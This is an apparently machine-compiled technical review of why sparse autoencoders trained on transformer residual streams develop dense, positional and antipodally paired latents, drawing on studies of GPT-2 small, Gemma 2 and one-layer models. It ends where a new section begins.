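# Dense and positional latents in sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream

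## Sparse autoencoders, the residual stream and activation density

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activations, which are vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. The SAE has many thousands of entries, called latents, and rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, a latent stands for one thing that a person can recognise and stays at zero on everything else. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a latent of this kind for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active.

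Some latents are less selective. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) describes a substantial group that fires on 10% to 50% of tokens, which is odd because SAEs are designed to find rarely used directions. Some of these latents, and some that fire less often, track a token's position in the text regardless of content. Whether these latents are a problem depends on the assumptions about the model that are built into an SAE, so this section starts with the model.

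### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer works on tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the computation. The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which supplies a vector of d numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vector. Every layer has two blocks, and each block computes something and adds it on:

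x ← x + attention(x, and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x ← x + MLP(x)

The running vector x is called the residual stream, and each token has its own. After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, turns x into a score for every possible next token, and a final step converts the scores to probabilities.

The attention block moves information between tokens. Each of its several heads assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, uses them to combine information from those positions' streams, and adds the result to the current stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) processes each token separately. It multiplies x by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number. The results are the activations of its neurons. Each neuron has an output vector, which the block multiplies by the neuron's activation. The block then adds the sum of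 these scaled vectors to the stream.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the residual stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything earlier blocks have written, because blocks only add to it. The stream is also the only channel between layers, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. Whatever a block writes into some part of the space stays there unless a later block removes it. An SAE on the residual stream therefore has to account for more than an SAE on the neurons of one MLP does. It has to represent the token's identity, whatever earlier layers computed about the token, any information about its position in the text, and the information the unembedding is about to use.

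The individual coordinates of the residual stream don't help in interpreting it. If the whole space is rotated, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model behaves identically, so there is no particular reason to expect coordinate 17 to mean anything. There is more reason to expect a single neuron to be meaningful, since the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

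The residual stream also has many more neurons writing to it than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream.

### Superposition and the sparsity assumption

Superposition is the leading explanation of how a model can represent more features than its activation space has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) starts from the idea that a model represents each feature as a direction, so that an activation vector is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but if the angles may be slightly off, the number that fit grows exponentially with d. The overlap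 between directions causes interference, because an active feature looks like slight activity in many others. When features are rarely active, few are active at the same time, and a nonlinear function can filter out most of the interference.

Their toy model shows how the number of features a model represents depends on how rarely those features are active. It compresses a list of feature values x into a smaller vector h = Wx and tries to recover the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The training loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the model gave the two most important features a dimension each and did not represent the other three. At S = 0.8 it represented four features by arranging them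 in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. This arrangement fails only when both features in a pair are active at once, which happens 4% of the time for a given pair. At S = 0.9 the model represented all five features, arranged as a pentagon.

The theory behind sparse dictionaries does not rule out dense features. In the toy model they take up more room, and the important ones get dimensions of their own. Sparsity is an assumption about the world, which Elhage and colleagues support by noting that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge and most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. They say that many features seem to be sparse, which is plausible, but not that all are. Every token has a position in its sentence, for example. The toy experiments also mostly gave all features the same sparsity, so they provide little evidence about how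 a handful of dense features would share a space with thousands of rare ones.

Later theory leaves the same gap. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) measures sparsity by the average number of active features and requires it to be far below the total. A model with ten thousand rare features and five that are nearly always on could meet that condition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated shape than a single direction. A dictionary contains only directions, so it would need several latents to cover such a feature.

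### The autoencoder

Suppose the stream really is a sum of a few directions out of a very large set. Recovering them from the vectors alone looks hopeless at first, because it means working out many thousands of amounts from far fewer numbers, and infinitely many answers fit. Bricken and colleagues stress that only the sparsity assumption makes the problem solvable: among all the answers that fit, one looks for an answer with very few nonzero amounts. Exact methods for this are slow. An SAE is a fast approximation that runs in two steps, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write in essentially this form:

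f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix E, adds a bias b and applies an activation function σ. The result f has one nonnegative entry per latent. The entry for latent i is fᵢ = σ(eᵢ·x + bᵢ), where the encoder vector eᵢ is the pattern that the latent detects. The decoder then computes the reconstruction x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, where c is a constant vector and dᵢ is the decoder vector for latent i. A signal with the same value on every token doesn't need a latent because c can represent it, so any information a dense latent carries is in how its value varies.

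Training adjusts E, D and the biases to make this loss small over billions of tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty that grows as f becomes less sparse (a different S from the one in the toy model), and λ sets the penalty's weight. Researchers train each SAE on a single layer. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) chose layer 8 of GPT-2 small, three quarters of the way up, because they expected a late layer to hold many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token.

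Four ways of applying the sparsity pressure come up throughout the literature.

The **L1 penalty** is the sum of the latents' values, S(f) = Σ fᵢ, usually with ReLU as the activation function. Its gradient is nonzero wherever a latent is active, so ordinary gradient training works, but it penalises large values as well as the number of active latents. If a latent with a decoder vector of length one should have the value a, minimising (a − f)² + λf gives f = a − λ/2, which is too small by λ/2.

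The **L0 penalty** counts the latents above zero and ignores their size, so it causes no such shrinkage. It adds the same λ to the loss for each active latent, whether that latent is common or rare, so training can keep a dense latent that improves the reconstruction enough. The count changes in whole steps and gives no gradient, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated the gradient of the average loss instead.

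**TopK** is an activation function that keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues don't need a penalty term because k directly sets the number of active latents.

**JumpReLU** keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, 0.9 stays 0.9 and 0.3 becomes 0. Training sets a separate threshold for each latent, which separates detecting whether the latent is active from estimating how strongly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues combine JumpReLU with the L0 penalty.

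None of these losses measures what the language model does next. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that a latent could in theory reflect a pattern in the text that the network never uses, so they checked their latents' effects on the model's output. Good scores on both parts of the loss also don't guarantee that the latents explain anything. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely large dictionary, with a latent for every possible vector, could reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active latent and explain nothing. Real dictionaries are far from perfect reconstruction. When the same team replaced GPT-4's true activations with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE, the model's predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

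### Activation density and L0

Bricken and colleagues define the density of a latent as the fraction of tokens on which its value is not zero. Write pᵢ for the activation density of latent i. The standard measure of how sparse a whole SAE is, also called L0, is the average number of latents active per token. The two are tied together:

L0 = average over tokens of (number of latents with fᵢ > 0) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M

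where M is the number of latents. An average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so this holds even when latents tend to fire together.

L0 alone does not reveal whether a dictionary contains dense latents. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with an L0 of 80, the average density is 80/16,384, or about 0.5%. A latent that fires on 40% of tokens is about 80 times denser than average but contributes only 0.4 to the L0. Fifty such latents would make up 0.3% of the dictionary and contribute 20, a quarter of the L0. The other 16,334 latents would contribute the remaining 60, with an average density of 0.37%.

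In published dictionaries, a few latents fire far more often than the rest. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Google's Gemma 2 9B, and fewer than 0.06% of the latents, or at most about 79, fired on more than 10% of tokens. If there were 79, they would supply at least about 8 of the active latents on an average token, in dictionaries whose L0 was below 100. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar spread in a model for reading medical scans. Over 500,000 samples, a very small number of latents were active on almost every sample, while one of the most interpretable fired on just 159. Density and interpretability were not correlated across that dictionary, but it had so few dense latents that the overall correlation is weak evidence about them in particular.

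Sun and colleagues call a latent dense when its density exceeds 0.1, and this report uses the same definition unless a study sets its own threshold. The cut-off is a convention. Density also depends on the text, so a latent for programming code will look dense on a corpus of software and sparse on a corpus of novels.

### Dense latents, position latents and features

"Dense" describes how often a latent is above zero, not what, if anything, it means. A position latent is one whose value depends on where the token is in the context (the stretch of text the model is processing), the paragraph or the sentence. A latent can have either property or both. One that fires only on the first token of every 1,024-token context is positional but not dense, since it is active on about 0.1% of tokens. One whose value rises steadily from the start of the context to the end may be active on most tokens,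 which would make it both dense and positional. One that fires on most nouns, wherever they appear, could be dense without being positional.

A feature is a signal that the language model itself represents, which a latent may or may not match. It is difficult to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and worked with the one on which a feature is a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. The word is also ambiguous, because Bricken and colleagues and Rajamanoharan and colleagues use it for the entries of a dictionary. Sun and colleagues call an entry a "latent", which leaves "feature" free to mean the signal that the entry might match.

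A dense latent, one that fires on a large share of tokens, could be a training artifact or could represent a signal in the model that is not sparse. An artifact comes from the autoencoder's objective or optimisation and matches nothing the model uses, so researchers would benefit from removing it. If the signal is real, the sparsity assumption fails for part of the residual stream, and a dictionary that suppresses the latent loses something the model relies on.

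The answer may differ between latents, and some cases may fall in between. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of several sparse features. They also warn that a group of dense latents may span the right subspace without any single latent aligning with a feature. Dense latents are so often active together that many different sets of directions would reconstruct the same signals equally well.

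## From one-layer MLP dictionaries to dense latents in deep models

When researchers began plotting activation densities in 2023, they were first puzzled by latents that almost never fired. They noticed dense latents over the following year, as they moved to deeper models, from MLP activations to the residual stream, and from the L1 penalty to newer ways of enforcing sparsity. Because these changes overlapped, it is hard to say which one was responsible for the dense latents.

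### The one-layer dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with a 128-dimensional residual stream and an MLP of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries on the activations of those neurons, not on the residual stream, using ReLU and an L1 penalty. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents and were trained on 8 billion activation vectors. Bricken and colleagues had no single reliable measure of a dictionary's quality, so they relied partly on a histogram of its latents' densities on a log scale. They looked at how many latents the dictionary had recovered and how rare the rarest ones were. They expected rare features to be the hardest to find because the training data contain few examples of them.

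Many of the histograms had two humps. In one run, the left hump was around a density of 10⁻⁷ and the right hump around 10⁻⁵, or one token in 100,000. Bricken and colleagues called the right hump the "high density cluster", though they noted that its densities were very low in absolute terms. The name can mislead readers now, because a typical latent in that cluster fired about ten thousand times less often than the 10% cut-off for a dense latent. Even a possible second peak near 10⁻³ was a hundred times below the cut-off. The latents in the cluster were the ordinary, successful ones, and the team's impression was that almost all of them were interpretable.

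Almost none of the latents in the left hump, the "ultralow density cluster", were interpretable. Bricken and colleagues thought this cluster was an artifact of training and not a property of the transformer. Longer training turned more of these latents off completely, which fits that view.

Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) also found a cluster of rare latents, this time in a dictionary trained on the MLP activations of a different one-layer model. About 60% of its 16,384 latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder direction, and 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average (the measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors). Their decoder vectors had no such common direction.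 A second dictionary, trained with a different random seed, had nearly the same average encoder direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the first. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflected something real about the model, though he could not work out what it meant. When he forced a new dictionary to stay at right angles to it, another rare cluster formed around a new direction.

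Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024), a set of informal research notes, proposed an explanation. The encoder in the 2023 work first subtracts the decoder's constant vector c from the activation vector. Some of the model's neurons are only weakly active across the whole dataset, so after the subtraction each has nearly the same nonzero value on every token. An encoder weight of the opposite sign on such a neuron lowers a latent's value by a nearly fixed amount on every token, as a more negative bias would. If a latent has not found a useful decoder vector, training pushes its value down whenever it fires. This lowers its bias, strengthens its opposite-sign weights on the weakly active neurons and shrinks its weights on all the others. All such latents therefore end up with nearly the same encoder vector. On this account, the L1 penalty had killed these latents before they found anything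 to represent.

The shared direction reappeared with a new random seed, and it depended on the transformer, because the transformer determines which neurons are quiet. Yet the latents that pointed along it represented nothing. Recurrence alone is therefore weak evidence that a dense latent represents something, since a dense latent that recurs across dictionaries could, in principle, have a similar origin.

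In the same notes, Anthropic's team reports an early example of latents that fire on over 10% of tokens. The team wanted to stop the L1 penalty from shrinking large values, so they replaced it with (A/B)·tanh(Bf), where f is the latent's value and A and B are constants. For small f this is roughly Af, so it pushes barely active latents toward zero about as strongly as L1 does. For large f the penalty levels off at A/B, so it hardly shrinks large values. At a given L0, dictionaries trained with this penalty recovered more of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions, often by a wide margin. Their latents were also much harder to interpret, which the team traced to a large increase in high-frequency latents, the most frequent of which fired on over 10% of tokens.

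The team tried a wide range of values for A and B, and several small changes to the architecture, but these latents remained. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that L1 prevents frequent latents by applying more downward pressure in total, because a strong enough tanh penalty should then have eliminated them too. These dictionaries appear to have been trained on MLP activations, which would mean that very frequent latents are not limited to dictionaries trained on the residual stream.

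### What the residual stream adds

Bricken and colleagues mention earlier residual-stream dictionaries for a 6-layer and a 12-layer transformer. A scaling study in the Transformer Circuits Thread (2024), Anthropic's online series of interpretability research, used the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer model. The two studies that describe dense latents in the most detail used the 12-layer GPT-2 small and the much larger Gemma 2 9B.

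One reason to expect more dense signals in the residual stream than in an MLP's activations is that some models, such as GPT-2, add a position vector to every token's stream before the first layer. MLP neurons can respond to position, but their activations don't include the position vector itself.

The residual stream at the first token is also unusual. Gao and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the vector there is generally more than ten times as long as at other positions, except in the early layers and the last one. They cite earlier work that explains this as a resting state for attention, in which a head attends to the first token when there is no useful information to move. Their measurements fit that explanation. Their dictionaries reconstructed the first position very accurately relative to the vector's length, but at the layers where this vector is long, replacing it with its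 reconstruction damaged predictions more than doing the same at other positions. They concluded that the long vector probably matters for predicting what follows later tokens, not what follows the first.

The stream also carries signals for the output, some of which could matter for almost every prediction, such as the model's confidence or the kind of word that should come next. An MLP's activations, by contrast, contain much that never reaches the rest of the model. Nanda pointed out that his model had 2,048 neurons writing to a stream of 512 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the activation space's dimensions could not affect the output. The model that Bricken and colleagues studied has the same ratio.

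The long first-token vector has been measured, and the position vectors are part of GPT-2's design, but the link from these to dense latents is an inference. One could test it directly by training dictionaries with the same loss on the MLP and on the residual stream of one layer, and comparing how many dense latents each contains.

### Recurring latents in GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues gave the first detailed description of individual dense latents. They trained many dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, varying the number of latents and other settings. When they examined the densest latents in each dictionary by hand, they kept finding the same few.

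The two densest latents were always a pair that tracked position. One was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger towards the end of the context, while the other was active on about 35% and grew stronger towards the beginning, excluding the first token. Gao and colleagues suspected that TopK was zeroing the lower values of both, in which case the underlying signal is present on more tokens than these percentages.

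The contexts in these experiments were only 64 tokens long, so "late in the context" means a few dozen words in. In contexts this short, it is hard to tell a latent for absolute position from one that tracks the distance from a natural starting point, such as a sentence or paragraph break. Later work examined that distinction in longer contexts.

The third densest latent detected the first token and was active on about 30% of tokens. Its most common value was between 14.6 and 14.8, and its large values always occurred on the first token. Only one token in 64 (1.6%) is a first token, so roughly 95% of the latent's activations must have been on other tokens. Those activations were much smaller, and Gao and colleagues could see no pattern in them. They conjectured that the small activations were interference, which occurs when other tokens' vectors happen to overlap with the first-token direction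 just enough to lift the latent above zero.

If they are right, this latent matches something real in the model, the unusually long vector at the first position, but its density is misleading because it mostly reflects noise and the signal itself is rare. Density alone cannot distinguish a latent like this from one whose signal is present on 30% of tokens.

A fourth latent, active on about 20% of tokens, responded most strongly to repetitive text such as runs of dates, chapter numbers, repeated phrases and records of chess games. Most of its activations were weaker, and again these looked unrelated to repetition. Together the four latents contribute about 1.25 to the L0, so in a dictionary with k = 32 they would make up around 4% of the latents active on an average token.

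The ten densest latents also often included pairs whose decoder vectors were nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity close to −1. The first-token latent and the repetition latent each seemed always to have an opposite. The less dense latent in a pair never appeared interpretable. Gao and colleagues conjectured that these pairs were symptoms of a failure in the optimisation. If the denser latent fires where it should not, it adds an unwanted vector to the reconstruction, and a latent that writes in the opposite direction can cancel it. If this is the second latent's only function, better training would remove the need for it. Sun and colleagues later proposed instead that the two latents together reconstruct a single direction of the residual stream.

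The evidence for the conjecture is thin. It rests on one layer of one small model and on the judgement that the weaker partner looked meaningless. No experiment tested whether the partner disappears when the optimisation improves. The evidence that the denser latents are real is better, though uneven. Recurrence across dictionaries is weak support, as the ultralow cluster illustrates. Stronger support comes from two latents that follow position, which the researchers could check directly against the text, and a third that takes nearly the same value on every first token.

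Gao and colleagues also identified a different way for a dictionary to become dense. GPT-2 small's stream has 768 dimensions. As k approaches that number, a dictionary can reconstruct the stream well by learning the k directions along which it varies most and using them on nearly every token, much as principal component analysis summarises data with a few directions. To check for this, they measured the average density of the 768 densest latents in each dictionary. Many dense latents began to appear at around k = 256. They were especially common at k = 512, where the latents also seemed noticeably less interpretable and had less sparse effects on the output.

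Some of that density is unavoidable, because a dictionary with 2,048 latents and k = 512 has an average density of 25% whatever it has learned. The handful of recurring latents is a separate phenomenon, since it does not depend on k being this large. One of the team's automatic measures also failed on dictionaries this dense. It scored simple text patterns by how well they predicted whether a latent would be active, and the latents of the 2,048-latent dictionary did well on it because a latent that is active nearly everywhere is trivial to predict.

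The log densities of the latents in these dictionaries formed roughly a single bell curve, without the separate ultralow-density cluster seen in 2023. This may be partly because Gao and colleagues added a second loss that trained inactive latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

### Frequency counts in Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared how often individual latents fired in three kinds of dictionary for Gemma 2 9B: JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs. They took the residual stream at three depths, after layers 9, 20 and 31. A Gated SAE computes two numbers for each latent, one to decide whether it is active and one to set its value. The counts covered 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about ten million tokens in all. They excluded special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a sequence, so a latent that fired only on that token would not appear in the counts.

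JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries consistently had more latents with densities above 10% than Gated ones, and JumpReLU had about as many as TopK or fewer. The number fell close to zero in the sparsest dictionaries, which also reconstructed the stream least well. In a comparison at an L0 of about 70, the JumpReLU and TopK histograms each had a small separate hump at the high-frequency end. The Gated histogram had no hump there, but it had more latents with densities between 1% and 10%. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 1%, the Gated dictionaries had about as many frequent latents as the JumpReLU ones, and considerably more at higher L0. Gated training may spread the same signals over a larger number of moderately frequent latents.

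A Gated SAE whose two encoders share their weights is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE, so both can express the same dictionaries. They are trained differently, with an L1 penalty in the Gated loss and an L0 penalty in the JumpReLU loss. The comparison also used the same model and layers, so the difference in the number of very frequent latents must come from training. This agrees with the tanh experiment, where the number of frequent latents rose once large values escaped the penalty. The latents are not necessarily artifacts, since an L1 penalty could equally well be suppressing a real signal.

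According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly had already reported in Anthropic's June 2024 research notes that TopK dictionaries have more high-frequency latents than Gated ones, and that these latents are less interpretable when the dictionary is not very sparse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues similarly found that very frequent latents in JumpReLU dictionaries tended to be harder to interpret, though less so in sparser ones.

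Their main interpretability study provides little evidence about this. Five people rated 405 randomly chosen latents and found the three kinds of dictionary similarly interpretable. But latents above the 10% mark made up less than 0.06% of any dictionary, so a random sample of 405 had less than a one-in-four chance of including even one. Overall scores for a dictionary can also miss such latents. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, warns that most work on improving them measures only reconstruction at a given sparsity and may therefore miss uninterpretable high-frequency latents.

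Rajamanoharan and colleagues treated the very frequent latents as a limitation of their method and expected that changing the loss could reduce their number, though they recognized that this might worsen reconstruction. JumpReLU dictionaries reconstructed the stream better than Gated ones at the same sparsity, but the team thought it plausible that Gated SAEs were already close to the best reconstruction possible without very frequent latents. In that case, a JumpReLU dictionary that lost its dense latents would also lose its advantage in reconstruction.

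## Why the training objective produces dense latents, often in opposite pairs

Dense latents lower the reconstruction error, and this alone favors keeping them during training. The loss adds a penalty each time a latent fires, but for a direction along which the residual stream varies a lot, the reduction in error outweighs the penalty on a large share of tokens. A latent's activation can't be negative, so a signal that varies both ways needs two latents, which is why dense latents tend to come in opposite pairs.

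### The price of a firing

The L0 loss is the squared error plus λ for every active latent. Suppose a latent has a unit decoder vector d, and the constant c and the other latents have reconstructed everything in a token's vector except a distance z along d. If the latent stays at zero, the squared error is z². If it fires with the value z, the error disappears and the penalty rises by λ. Firing therefore lowers the loss by z² − λ, which is positive whenever z is greater than √λ, regardless of how often the latent fires on other tokens.

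JumpReLU training should find roughly this threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that the gradient pushes a latent's threshold up when activations that only just reach it improve the reconstruction by less than λ on average, and down when the average improvement is more than λ. For a latent that reads its signal perfectly and doesn't overlap with others, the threshold settles at √λ. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the same rule from the theory of sparse coding. Its threshold is √(2λ) only because it halves the squared error.

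Now suppose that z varies from token to token along a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean zero and variance σ². The mean is zero because c can absorb any constant part. The signal is worth encoding on every token where its size, positive or negative, exceeds √λ. If σ² = 4λ, the standard deviation is 2√λ, so the threshold is half a standard deviation from the mean. A Gaussian variable lies further out than that about 62% of the time. Half of those cases are positive and half are negative, so two latents that share the work would each fire on about 31% of tokens. Other variances give other densities:

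| Variance of the signal | Tokens on which it is worth encoding | Density of each latent in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25λ | 5% | 2% |
| λ | 32% | 16% |
| 4λ | 62% | 31% |
| 16λ | 80% | 40% |
| 100λ | 92% | 46% |

A signal can produce dense latents without being large. Each latent in the pair fires on more than 10% of tokens once the signal's variance exceeds about 0.6λ.

The incentive to encode a dense signal is also strong. With σ² = 4λ, ignoring the signal adds an average of 4λ per token to the loss. Encoding it with two latents removes 97% of the variance and lowers that to about 0.74λ, including the penalty. A latent that fires on one token in a thousand would need a value of about 57√λ to reduce the loss as much, whereas the dense signal's typical size is 2√λ.

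### Why one signal takes two latents

A latent with decoder vector d can only add positive multiples of d to the reconstruction, so it covers half of a line. To cover the other half, the dictionary needs a second latent that detects the opposite pattern and writes −d. One latent fires when z is above √λ, the other fires when z is below −√λ, and neither fires in between.

Training could instead use only one latent by moving c to the low end of the line, so that nearly every token lies on the positive side. For the signal with variance 4λ, the best arrangement of this kind has a loss of about 0.97λ per token, compared with 0.74λ for the pair. The pair's loss is lower because c can sit in the middle, where the tokens are most crowded, and tokens close to c need no latent.

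A signal with only two values needs only one latent, so a dense latent can lack an opposite partner. If some property is present on 30% of tokens, c can take the value for "absent" and a single latent can fire on the 30%. If the property is present on 70% of tokens, the training objective favors setting c to the value for "present", with the latent pointing the other way and firing on the 30% of tokens that lack the property. A dense latent can therefore represent the absence of the property that a researcher would naturally name.

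In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) solved a version of this problem exactly, for an L1 penalty and data that vary along a single line. He proved that some optimal solution always uses at most two latents, and that when it uses two, they point in opposite directions. Even if a small group of tokens has very high values, adding a separate latent for that group doesn't lower the loss further. When he trained ten latents on such data, eight became inactive and the other two matched the predicted formula.

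The number of latents needed depends on the best value of c, which is the median of the data when the L1 penalty is small. If more than half of the tokens share the lowest value, the median is that value, all other values lie on one side of it, and one latent is enough. Otherwise the median has data on both sides, and the dictionary needs two latents. At most half of the tokens can lie on either side of a median, so each latent in the optimal pair has a density of at most 50%.

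Dorrell notes that this agrees with the 10% to 50% range that Sun and colleagues describe. The agreement is only partial, because they also cite earlier work with latents that fire on more than half of all tokens. Those latents are not a serious problem for the general account, because under an L0 penalty the best value of c is where the tokens are most concentrated, and for a lopsided signal more than half of the tokens can lie on one side of that point.

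### How L1 and TopK change the sum

An L1 penalty shrinks the best value to z − λ/2, so the latent fires whenever z exceeds λ/2. This λ has different units from the λ in the L0 loss, so the two numbers are not comparable. Firing reduces the loss by (z − λ/2)², which is close to zero for values just above the threshold. If the signal is again Gaussian with a standard deviation of twice the threshold, the two latents still fire on 31% of tokens each, but they reduce the loss along the line by 42%, compared with 81% under L0. For a rare feature whose value is ten times the threshold, the reduction falls much less, from 99% to 81%.

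So L1 allows dense latents but makes them less favorable relative to rare latents with large values. That fits the counts from Gemma 2 9B, where Gated dictionaries, trained with L1, had fewer latents above 10% density than JumpReLU ones. The way the penalties act on the weights may also contribute. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that JumpReLU's L0 penalty gives a gradient only to the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights learn only from the reconstruction error, which doesn't steer their directions away from dense signals. An L1 penalty, by contrast, affects the encoder weights directly. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and a calculation for one isolated direction can't show how thousands of latents compete.

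TopK has no explicit sparsity penalty, but it limits each token to k latents. If the candidates' decoder vectors are at right angles, keeping a latent of value z reduces the squared error by z², so it is best to keep the k largest. The k-th largest value on the token is then the threshold, in place of √λ. On a token with many strong signals, the threshold is high and a dense latent with a modest value drops out. Gao and colleagues suspected that this was happening to the position latents in GPT-2 small. On a token with few strong signals, the threshold is low. As they acknowledge, TopK makes every token use exactly k latents even when fewer would do, so weak activations can fill the remaining places without a penalty.

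### What the derivation leaves open

The calculation assumes that the latent reads z without error, that the other latents don't change when it fires, and that training finds the best solution. The requirement that d have length one matters mainly for L1. Without it, training could avoid the L1 penalty by making the latent values tiny and the decoder vectors long. This rescaling wouldn't change the L0 penalty.

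A more important limitation is that the loss depends only on how the residual stream varies along d, not on whether the variation comes from one dense feature or many sparse ones. Suppose there are no dense features, only 1,000 sparse ones, each active on 1% of tokens with a squared value of 10λ. Each has a cosine similarity of 0.1 or −0.1 with some direction d, with the signs chosen at random. About ten are active on a typical token, and their overlaps with d add up to a roughly bell-shaped signal with variance λ. A pair of latents along d would therefore lower the loss, with each one firing on around 15% of tokens.

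If the dictionary had missed most of the 1,000 sparse features, the pair could substitute for them while adding little to the sparsity penalty. The pair would be useless if the dictionary already represented those features well, because nothing would be left over along d. Such a substitution is one possible origin of the noisy mixtures of sparse features that Sun and colleagues suspect. The sparsity penalty thus explains why a dictionary encodes dense variation when it is present, but not what that variation consists of.

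### Measuring the pairs

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents really come in opposite pairs. They gave every latent i an antipodality score:

sᵢ = maximum over all j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

For each other latent in the dictionary, the cosine similarity of the two encoder vectors is multiplied by that of the two decoder vectors, and the latent's score is the largest product. If both similarities are −0.95, the product is 0.90. If the decoder vectors are opposite but the encoder vectors are at right angles, the product is zero. An opposite pair therefore scores high only if the two latents detect opposite patterns and also write opposite vectors. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles, so their scores are close to zero.

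A pair of near-identical latents would also score 0.90, because the product of the two similarities is positive whether both are positive or both are negative. Sun and colleagues ruled this out by checking the similarities separately, and found that scores approached 1 only where both were close to −1. The sparsity constraint also gives a reason to expect no duplicates in the dictionaries they studied. Under an L0 penalty, two identical latents add 2λ to the loss when one could do the same job for λ, and under TopK they take up two of the k places when one would be enough. An L1 penalty doesn't discourage duplicates, since splitting a value between two identical latents leaves the total penalty unchanged. Dorrell's proof allows duplicates for this reason, and he says he can't explain why his trained dictionary ended up with a single pair.

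Scores rose strongly with density, and most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend appeared in JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, including one for layer 16, and in TopK dictionaries that Sun and colleagues trained on layer 25 of the same model and layer 11 of GPT-2 small. It therefore holds for more than one model, activation function and research group's training code.

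Pairing is less consistent among latents that are active on 10% to 30% of tokens. Some of these have no close opposite, including some that favour next tokens starting with a particular letter. This is roughly what we would expect if many of the less dense latents represent properties that are either present or absent, while the densest ones represent signals that vary in both directions.

### Two halves of a signal, or an error and its correction

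On the account derived above, an opposite pair is the best available solution when latents can't be negative. If Gao and colleagues were right that the second latent only cancels the first one's errors, the pair would instead be a symptom of poor optimisation.

The two accounts differ on when the latents should fire. If one latent cancels another's mistakes, both have to be active on the same tokens, whereas two latents that cover opposite halves of a line should never be active together. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper on latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, most such latents have an opposite partner with which they never co-occur. The encoder vectors also support the second account. If one latent responds to a pattern and the other to its reverse, an input that strongly activates one will suppress the other, which would make the suppressed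 latent very bad at correcting the active one.

*Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, 2025) likewise describes the pairs as jointly reconstructing particular directions of the residual stream. The evidence clearly favours this reading in general, but Gao and colleagues may still be right about individual cases. They reported only the similarity of the decoder vectors, and for latents in layer 8, so the partner of their first-token latent may indeed cancel errors.

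The newer reading also helps explain their observation that the less dense partner never looked interpretable. If one latent responds to high values of a signal, its partner responds to low values, and the tokens on which the signal is low may have little else in common. Someone who looks at the partner alone would therefore see apparently random text. It would be better to subtract one latent's value from the other's and study the result as a single signed quantity.

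### Letting latents be negative

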